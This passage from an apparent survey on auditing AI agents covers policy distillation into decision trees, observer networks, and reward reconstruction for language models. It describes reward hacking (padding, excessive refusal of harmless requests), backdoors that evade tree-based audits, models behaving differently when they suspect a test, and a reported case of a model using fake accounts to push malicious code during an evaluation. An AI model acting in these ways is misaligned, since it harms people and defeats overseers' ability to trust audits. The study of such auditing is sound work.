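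Their method, MoËT, raises fidelity by dividing the states into regions with slanted boundaries and using a separate tree in each region. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time, so it must approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. On cart-pole, MoËT's fidelity was over 99%, and the whole policy reduced to a single test of whether a weighted sum of four measurements exceeded −1. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a version of MoËT beats VIPER on fidelity and reward. But in *MAVIPER* (2022), Milani, Zhang and colleagues judged the difference in performance too small to justify a more complicated policy.

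How much fidelity would an auditor need? Suppose the tree breaks a rule with probability *p* during *T* steps, and the tree and the network disagree on an average share δ of the steps the tree takes. By the argument that bounds compounding error in a clone, the network breaks the rule with probability at most

*p* + *T*δ.

The bound is useful only if disagreements are very rare. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the networks that controlled teams of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees. The trees' fidelity was 97.9%, and their calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the researchers' limit of 1%. But with δ at 2.1%, the bound exceeds 100% after 48 steps. Guaranteeing that the networks also stay below 1% for 200 steps would require no more than about 3.5 disagreements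 per 100,000 steps. A test on 20,000 examples, the number Farooq and Iqbal used, could not establish this even if it found no disagreements.

Farooq and Iqbal instead checked the result by simulating the original networks many times. The safety figures differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points, so the disagreements evidently made little difference to safety in ordinary flights. But the simulations estimate the networks' collision rate directly, and the analysis of the trees adds little to that estimate. The analysis also relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a formal guarantee. The trees do help explain the drones' behaviour. For example, 18% of the trees' tests concern the distance to the nearest target.

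Fidelity also depends on the copy's inputs. When Farooq and Iqbal trained trees on the drones' raw observations, fidelity was only 78.2%. They reached 97.9% by designing 50 more informative features, such as distances and the messages received from other drones. A tree with fixed actions at its leaves cannot exactly match a policy with continuous actions, because it can output only as many values as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the resulting rounding error changes how the controlled system moves.

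A tree with very high average fidelity could still miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data VIPER collects. If the trigger is a mark on the screen and the tree's only input is the ball's position, the tree cannot represent the trigger at all.

### Readable trees and teams of agents

A tree that software can check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) simplifies extracted trees one change at a time, running the policy after each change and keeping it only if a statistical test finds that the reward is not appreciably worse. This makes sense for a tree that will replace the network, but it could be counterproductive when auditing the network, because a change that does not appreciably lower the reward may still remove the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

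Copying can also waste a small tree's few nodes. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, limited trees to three levels of tests, which allows at most eight leaves. On a 12-by-12 grid with slippery ice and holes, the best unrestricted policy often passes through an area on the right. VIPER's tree used leaves to copy that policy's actions there, but it was too simple to guide the agent to that area, and the agent fell into holes on the left. The tree scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible.

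Vos and Verwer's alternative, OMDT, searches directly for the small tree that earns the most reward, and it scored 0.68 on the same grid. Given two hours, it did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks, and for 7 of the 13 it proved that its tree was the best possible of that size. VIPER did much better at tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states. OMDT requires a complete description of the environment and its rewards. Because it doesn't use the original agent, it can produce a readable replacement but no evidence about an agent already in use.

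At the other extreme, a program called dtcontrol produces decision trees with no size limit that copy a policy exactly, so any proof about the tree also holds for the original policy. In one of Vos and Verwer's navigation tasks, the exact copy needed 68 decision nodes, while a tree with 7 performed equally well. Exact copying is feasible there because the task has only 125 states.

When several agents are copied separately, the copies may fail to work together. Milani and colleagues tested this on a task where two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real, so that an adversary cannot tell which to attack. When VIPER copied each defender separately, both decision trees mostly tracked the real target. Their own method, MAVIPER, grows the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. Its defenders divided the targets between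 them and succeeded 77% of the time against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for the separately trained defenders.

When one agent in a team used a MAVIPER decision tree with up to six levels, the team kept at least 75% of its original performance. Milani and colleagues measured performance rather than similarity because they intended to replace the networks with the trees.

### An observer trained on many agents

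All the copying methods above need either the agent's answers to chosen questions or a full model of its task. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict agents it could only watch. It has three modules:

- *The character net* reads records of an agent's past episodes and summarises them as a short list of numbers.
- *The mental state net* reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
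- *The prediction net* combines both summaries with the current state, and predicts the agent's next action, which object it will end up taking and where it is likely to go.

The three modules train together on a large population of agents. In each training example, the network receives some of one agent's past behaviour and predicts what that agent does next. It learns what the agents have in common and how to recognise, from a few observations, what is distinctive about a new one.

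All the experiments used grids of 11 by 11 tiles, where an agent could move in four directions or stay still. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose its actions at random with its own fixed probabilities, and the researchers trained each observer on 1,000 such agents. The observers' predictions came close to the best possible predictions, as given by Bayes' rule.

Each of the next agents had its own preferences among four objects and planned a perfect route to one of them. After watching a single episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would head for on a new grid. The researchers then gave 20% of the agents a large penalty for every move, so those agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent made a long trip to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's estimate of its preference was less certain,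 and it predicted that the agent would take whichever object was closest next time.

A harder test used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning as the agents. Some could not see the grid, some could see nearby tiles but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted 120 new ones. The table shows its average log loss on the next action and the typical probability it gave to the action the agent took.

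| What ToMnet could use besides the current state | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.12 | 33% |
| The current episode so far | 0.98 | 38% |
| Past episodes | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, but with summaries of past episodes shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 18% |

Guessing equally among the five actions would give 20%, so predictions based on a summary of the wrong agent were worse than chance. ToMnet also split the agents with sight but no memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a distinction the researchers had not noticed.

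### Predicting agents with false beliefs

An agent may act on a belief that is no longer true. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts away a toy and Anne moves it while Sally is out of the room. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look for the toy where she left it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for agents that could see only the five-by-five area around them. An agent saw its preferred object, then had to visit another tile before it could go back. When it reached that tile, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if it could see the swap, but its next move did not change if the swap happened out of sight.

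ToMnet received the entire grid as input, including swaps that the agent missed, but it correctly predicted that the agent would react differently to swaps it saw and swaps it missed. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps. It was less precise about the limits of the agent's vision, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's next move when they had none.

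In a further experiment, ToMnet learned to predict where an agent believed each object was. Its training labels were the agents' reports of their beliefs, which an auditor may not be able to get. These reports came from an extra output attached to each agent's network and had no effect on the agent's actions, so predicting a report correctly would not prove that the agent was acting on that belief.

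### Agents outside the training population

ToMnet's predictions depend on the new agent resembling those it trained on. The experiment with random agents makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. The researchers drew each agent's action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α determines how predictable the agents are. After seeing one action, an ideal observer expects the agent to repeat it with probability

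(1 + α) / (1 + 5α).

In a population of highly predictable agents (α = 0.01), an agent seen taking an action once has a 96% chance of repeating it. In a more erratic population (α = 3), the chance is 25%. After one observation of an agent from the second population, an observer trained on the first will therefore assign a 96% probability to a repeat, when the right answer is 25% on average. Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that ToMnet was worse at predicting agents from populations it had not been trained on.

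Training on both populations solves this problem, because the observer learns to infer which kind of agent it is watching. Five identical actions in a row, for example, are about 100 times as likely from the predictable population. But this works only if the training population includes agents like the new one. The 120 test agents in the harder experiment were new, but they had the same designs and tasks as the training agents. The researchers had produced these 120 from only 30 trained networks by switching which object each one preferred. None of the experiments included agents that behaved differently because someone was watching.

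Longer tasks cause further errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) that ToMnet compresses an agent's whole history into one summary, which loses details from long ago. Their network, ToMMY, stores past events separately and looks up the relevant ones. It predicted preferences better than ToMnet, including when both were trained on three-room episodes and tested on five-room ones. It also did better on a false-belief test in which the observer had to remember where some keys had been several rooms earlier.

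Neither design was enough to predict rare actions. Agents seldom picked anything up, and only networks trained on a balanced mix of actions learned to predict when an agent would do so. This is a serious problem for audits because the actions an auditor most wants to predict are often rare.

### Inferring a program from behaviour

People often predict what strangers will do without considering their goals. A driver expects a pedestrian at a crossing to wait for the light and then walk, wherever the pedestrian is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in ROTE, a method that describes an agent's routine as a short computer program.

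A language model reads a record of what the agent observed and did, and writes many Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then scores each program with Bayes' rule:

P(program | record) is proportional to P(program) × the product over all steps of P(action | observation, program).

Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so a single unexpected action does not rule the program out. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies the program's score by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.025. A program that is right on all ten steps therefore scores 36² ≈ 1,300 times as high as one that is right on eight, if both were equally plausible beforehand. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the best programs and combines their predictions, weighting each by its program's probability.

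Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents move coloured blocks and in a simulated household. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included a behaviour-cloning network based on the work of Rabinowitz and colleagues. It also predicted people's moves on the grid about as well as other people did. The ten artificial agents on the grid were hand-written programs, which favours a method that infers programs. However, the tests also included human players and household agents that ran on language models.

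An auditor can read such a program, edit it and run it in a new setting. The program describes only the policy, so it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a reward from a planner. But several programs may fit the same record, and choosing the shortest could leave out a rare exception. A proof about the inferred program would have the same limit as a proof about an extracted tree.

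### Finding the agent in raw data

Most of these methods assume that the observer knows which part of the scene is the agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to find the agent and infer its policy at the same time, from observations that contain no recorded actions. Their observer starts as a copy of an agent trained on a different task. It imagines that some agent in the scene has similar machinery, and predicts the next state by averaging over what that agent might do:

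P(*s*′ | *s*) = the sum over all actions *a* of P(*a*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Training adjusts the imagined agent until these predictions match what happens next. One penalty keeps it similar to the original copy, and another discourages it from spreading probability over many actions.

In the experiment, the observer began with an agent that had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. It then watched a second agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the observer could play the second agent's game far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the agent itself, which suggests the observer had learned to ignore the decoy.

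This first test was small, with five runs and one decoy. Kuhn and colleagues also chose a starting agent with the same structure as the one they wanted to detect. A decoy that moved predictably without pursuing a goal, like a ball rolling downhill, might be harder to tell apart from an agent than a decoy that moved at random.

### What each method needs to see

| Method | Access to the agent | Other requirements | Result |
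|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Its action in any state, plus its action values or probabilities | A simulator | A tree that software can check |
| Farooq and Iqbal's trees | Its actions in recorded states, plus parts of its network | A simulator and hand-designed features | Estimated probabilities of breaking safety rules |
| OMDT | None | A full model of the environment and its rewards | A small tree that could replace the agent |
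| ToMnet | Records of states and actions | Records of many similar agents | Predictions of actions and goals |
| ROTE | Records of observations and actions | A language model | Readable programs with probabilities |
| Kuhn and colleagues' observer | Observations only | A similar agent trained on another task | An estimated policy |

An auditor who can query the agent but cannot see its action values or probabilities can still use plain DAgger and accept a larger tree. When a solver finds a state where the copy fails, as happened with toy Pong, the auditor can also put the original in that state to see whether it fails too. An auditor who has only records must wait for the state to occur, and an agent that knows about the audit may be able to avoid it.

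## Auditing an agent by reconstructing its reward

A copied policy shows what an agent does in the situations an auditor thinks to examine. A reconstructed reward might also show what the agent's training encouraged, and so which habits could appear in other situations. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons of responses and then scores new ones. If those people tended to prefer long answers, the language model can raise its score by padding its responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task well.

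To reconstruct the reward, the auditor treats the language model as a demonstrator, with the prompt as the starting state and the response as the trajectory. Some methods count each token as an action, while others count the whole response as one action. Using one action removes much of the usual ambiguity about the reward. Potential-based shaping can normally shift reward between steps, but with only one step it can only add the same constant to every response to a given prompt.

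### The log ratio of two policies

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a language model before and after preference training and look for a reward that would explain the change. This training rewards the model for responses that score well, but penalises it for moving away from the earlier version. For one prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the earlier model gives response *y*, and let π(*y*) be the probability under a candidate for the new model. Training looks for the π that maximises

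the average of *R*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where the average is over the candidate's own responses, *R* is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution follows from a short argument:

- Define π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1.
- Rearranging gives *R*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*.
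- Putting this into the objective leaves β log *Z* minus β times the average of log(π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)).
- That average measures how far π is from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

If training reaches this optimum, the reward equals β times the log ratio of the new policy to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Beigi and colleagues take β to be 1 in this step. The formula is the maximum-entropy model again, except that the agent starts from the old policy's probabilities instead of giving every response equal probability.

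Suppose the earlier model gives a long answer to some prompt 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and the trained model gives each half the time. The ratio is 2.5 for the long answer and 0.625 for the short one, so the long answer's score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. The auditor cannot tell whether the two rewards were 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100. If β was 0.1 rather than 1, the true difference was 0.14.

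### How IR³ works

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could calculate the log ratio directly, but would get a single number with no explanation attached. IR³ needs only samples from the two models, and it produces a separate network that the auditor can take apart:

1. *Sample.* Give both models the same prompts, and collect one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one. The standard dataset has 50,000 of these comparisons.
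2. *Score.* Train a network to pick out the trained model's response from the five. The network gives each response a score, and the exponential of that score determines the probability of choosing it.
3. *Split.* Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the score. This is a second network, which rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The score is a weighted sum of that activity, so it also becomes a sum of contributions from the features.
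4. *Flag.* Take a set of responses already known to be hacked, and find the features that add unusually much to their scores.
5. *Label.* Ask GPT-4o to summarise what the 100 passages that most strongly activate each flagged feature have in common.

Bayes' rule shows why the second step recovers the log ratio. Each of the five responses is equally likely beforehand to be the trained model's. If response *i* is the trained model's, the probability of the whole set is π(*yᵢ*) times π₀ for each of the other four. This equals π(*yᵢ*)/π₀(*yᵢ*) times the product of π₀ over all five. That product is the same whichever response is the trained model's, so it cancels, and the probability of each response is proportional to its ratio. A perfect network's scores must therefore be the log ratios plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In a set with one long and one short answer from the example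 above, the long one is the trained model's with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 0.625) = 80%.

IR³ flags a feature if its average contribution on the hacked responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For example, a helpfulness feature might usually contribute 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contribute 2.2 on hacked responses. IR³ would not flag it, because 2.2 is only 0.4 standard deviations above its usual average. A repetition feature might usually contribute 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contribute 1.1 on hacked responses. IR³ would flag this feature, even though its contribution is smaller, because 1.1 is three standard deviations above its usual average.

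### How closely the scores match the true reward

Beigi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, so that they could compare each reconstructed reward with the true one. They report a rank correlation between the two of at least 0.89 in every case, but their detailed results range from 0.81 to 0.89 and average about 0.86. The reconstructed and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. Their top tenths, where hacked responses are most likely to be, had 89% to 93% of responses in common. For the reward model with the highest correlation, 5,000 comparisons gave a correlation of only 0.79, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 made no difference.

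A reward that ranks existing responses well can still mislead a model trained on it. Beigi and colleagues therefore went back to the earlier model and trained it on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new versions to the original trained models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a further comparison, IR³'s version won 48.1% of the time, and a model trained to copy the trained model's responses won 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses, did slightly better at 49.6%, but it doesn't build a separate reward that an auditor could split into features.

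### Detecting reward hacking

The detection tests covered three settings:

- *Synthetic over-optimisation.* A language model trains on an imperfect reward model while a different reward serves as the measure of true quality.
- *Length bias.* The reward model favours long answers, whether or not the extra text is useful.
- *Excessive caution.* The language model refuses harmless requests.

The table shows how well three scores separated hacked responses from clean ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

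| Setting | Score from the flawed reward model | Simple rule for that setting | Flagged features in IR³ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

IR³ had its smallest advantage on length bias, where a simple rule already worked fairly well. The labels for the features it flagged were plausible. For length bias, it flagged 22 features, which fell into groups for wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. For excessive caution, it flagged 19 features, which covered refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

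Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90%, which means that over 90% of the responses they flag are hacked. They don't report that figure in their results, although a strict enough threshold might achieve it. In ordinary use, precision would depend heavily on how common hacking is. A detector with a score of 0.91 might catch 80% of hacked responses and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. If one response in 100 is hacked, only about 5% of the responses it flags will be hacked.

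The best evidence that the flagged features matter comes from penalising them. Beigi and colleagues trained the model further on a reward that subtracted these features' contributions instead of adding them. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the synthetic setting, the gap between the flawed reward and true quality fell from 1.86 to 0.41. The best rival method reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 14.5% and the gap only to 1.08. If IR³ had flagged features that merely accompanied the hacking, penalising them would probably have helped much less.

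### What the comparison leaves out

An auditor outside the company may be unable to sample from the earlier model. Even an auditor with access can use IR³ to explain only what changed between the two versions. If both versions flatter users equally often, the ratio for flattering responses is 1, and flattery adds nothing to the score. A clean result therefore can't rule out bad habits the model already had before preference training.

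The fourth step also requires examples of the hacking the auditor wants to find. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but acknowledge that the auditor must already know what hacking looks like to collect them. The detection figures measure how well IR³ detects a familiar kind of hacking, and a new kind might involve none of the flagged features. The auditor could instead read all the features with large positive weights, but would have to judge without examples which were legitimate.

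IR³ also has a more basic limit, because the argument about the five responses doesn't depend on there being a reward. The network learns the log ratio of any two models, however the second one was produced. If a developer had trained the second model to imitate a talkative writer, IR³ would reconstruct a reward for talkativeness that nobody had used and that the model might not pursue in any useful sense. The tests show that IR³ recovers a reward when one was used, but not that a model with a high score for some feature would seek out that feature by new means, as an agent pursuing a goal would.

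### An earlier reconstruction

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, had already applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored each trained model's responses higher than those of the same model before training. Their reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent a text. In fitting it, they penalised ranking a toxic response above a non-toxic one twice as heavily as they credited ranking the two correctly by the same margin.

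In a preliminary test, the models completed 250 sentences of the form "The neighbour is …" with an adjective. The reconstructed reward achieved 75% precision and 90% recall, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. This is Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower values than the one Beigi and colleagues report. Joselowitz and colleagues had paired non-toxic completions from the trained model with toxic ones from the earlier model, so the data already reflected the distinction they were looking for.

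In the main experiment, the reconstructed rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Both were more accurate than the reward used to train the models. The extra accuracy helps in a toxicity detector but is a drawback in an audit, because a faithful reconstruction should reproduce the original reward's mistakes, which a model might have learned to exploit.

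### Reporting uncertainty

A single reconstructed reward doesn't show that other rewards would have fitted almost as well. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a probability for every possible set of feature weights. They treat each response as one action, whose reward is a weighted sum of features, which again come from the language model. They compare the trained model's response with the earlier model's using the formula that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations, with a fixed sensitivity to reward. Before seeing any data, they assume that every weight is probably close to zero, and they then update this assumption in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result.

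The spread of the remaining possibilities shrank in every round. In a comparison using Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithm of a measure of the total spread was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with sequential rounds. That is a huge reduction in volume, but it is divided among many weights. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's representation of a text, the typical uncertainty of each weight was only about 16% lower with sequential rounds. A smaller spread also shows only that the data favour some weighted sums of these features over others, not that the true reward is such a sum.

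Bou and colleagues also wanted the method to identify texts for which its reward is unreliable. Its uncertainty correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training examples. Much of this correlation probably follows from the arithmetic, because small uncertainties in the weights add up to a large uncertainty in the total reward when a text's features are extreme. The uncertainty is still useful for finding unusual texts, but it can miss a text that looks ordinary and gets the wrong reward.

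Training the earlier model on the reconstructed reward was a more telling test. With the reward from the first round of inference, the model learned to hack it, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-response. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these problems. An auditor who had stopped after the first round and checked only how the reward ranked existing responses could have missed the hacking.

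A reward based on toxicity is also easy to reconstruct, since single words often reveal toxicity. When Bou and colleagues tried to reconstruct a reward for helpfulness, they predicted the better response in only 72.5% of pairs with a model of 1 billion parameters and 72.9% with a model of 8 billion.

### Choosing the motives in advance

IR³ finds its features first and names them afterwards. Another approach starts with a short list of motives that people understand and estimates how much weight the agent gives each one. This doesn't require an earlier version of the agent, but it can't identify motives missing from the list.

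Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In their test, someone has baked a cake, and the language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it. It then picks one of eight remarks, which are four descriptions and their negations. The psychological model assumes that a speaker chooses noisily between remarks according to a weighted sum of three values:

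- *Informational value* is the log of the probability that the listener will infer the right number of stars.
- *Social value* is the average number of stars the listener will infer, because a higher rating is nicer to hear.
- *Presentational value* is high if the remark makes the speaker appear to have the balance of honesty and kindness that they want to project.

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" is 80% sure of this and expects 1.2 stars on average, while one who hears "not amazing" is 30% sure and expects 2.2 stars. Saying "not amazing" instead of "terrible" therefore gains 1.0 in social value and loses ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98 in informational value. If we ignore the third value, a speaker who weights the other two equally will choose each remark about half the time, and a speaker who nearly always says "terrible" must give more weight to information.

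Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with up to three levels of reasoning effort. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected direction, but further than they shifted people's. In separate tests, they followed eight training runs that combined two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the method.

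For the commercial models, the inferred weights predicted held-out choices with half the average squared error of randomly chosen weights (0.03 against 0.06). Beating random weights is a weak test, since it does not show that these three motives explain the choices better than three others would. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about what to say, and their answers may differ from what they would tell a user who has written a bad poem.

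Shinde and Doshi also chose their categories in advance when they inferred the preferences of computer intruders. Their data came from six attacks staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They turned each computer's log into a graph showing which programs and files had affected one another, then matched parts of the graph to templates for eight actions, such as gaining higher privileges or deleting evidence. This reduced one graph of 196,502 nodes to 17 actions. The table shows the features with the highest inferred weights and the rank correlation between the weights from two inference methods.

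| Attack | Actions | Highest weights | Correlation |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | Attributability, discoverability, impact, evasion, sophistication | 0.94 |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | Attributability, discoverability | 0.82 |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | Attributability, discoverability, impact, evasion | 0.94 |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | Attributability, discoverability, impact | 0.77 |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | Attributability, discoverability, impact | 0.94 |
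| THEIA-2 | 11 | Attributability, discoverability, impact, evasion | 0.94 |

The inferred weights make every intruder appear to want to be identified and discovered, probably because of how Shinde and Doshi defined the features. "Attributability" is active when the intruder contacts an outside server, and "discoverability" when they download a tool. The attack requires both. The method also treats failure as a lack of interest. Three of the intruders failed to erase their files, and the inferred weights show little preference for evasion, but they may have lacked the skill or the time. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which an observer who assumes competence mistakes an inability for a preference.

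The table gives only limited support for using such weights to recognise an intruder who changes tools. CADETS-3 and THEIA-2 have the same top group, as do CADETS-4 and THEIA-1, so an analyst would have to tell them apart by smaller differences in the weights. Those differences may not be reliable when a trajectory has as few as seven actions.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the agent's observed behaviour is representative of its behaviour elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found reason to doubt this. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

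A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure this by having an investigator examine transcripts of its own audits, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the transcripts there was evidence linking awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three other Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

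Suppose a model breaks no rules in 1,000 tests. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, an auditor can be 95% confident that it breaks them less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. But if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of cases, only the other 40 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. For those situations, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 7%. This is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would.

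Awareness can also make behaviour worse. During a cyber-security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve harmful code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations at AISI. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications for this were invalid. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

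Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

Reconstructing a reward does not avoid this problem. IR³ learns the log ratio only for the prompts the auditor supplies. If preference training had taught a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly when they looked like tests, a reconstruction from test-like prompts would show a strong reward for refusing. More prompts of the same kind would narrow Bou and colleagues' range of possible rewards around that result. An auditor could instead take prompts from records of ordinary use, which are less likely to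 look like tests. But the situations that matter most in a safety audit are rare in such records, and any prompts the auditor writes to fill the gap might again look like tests.
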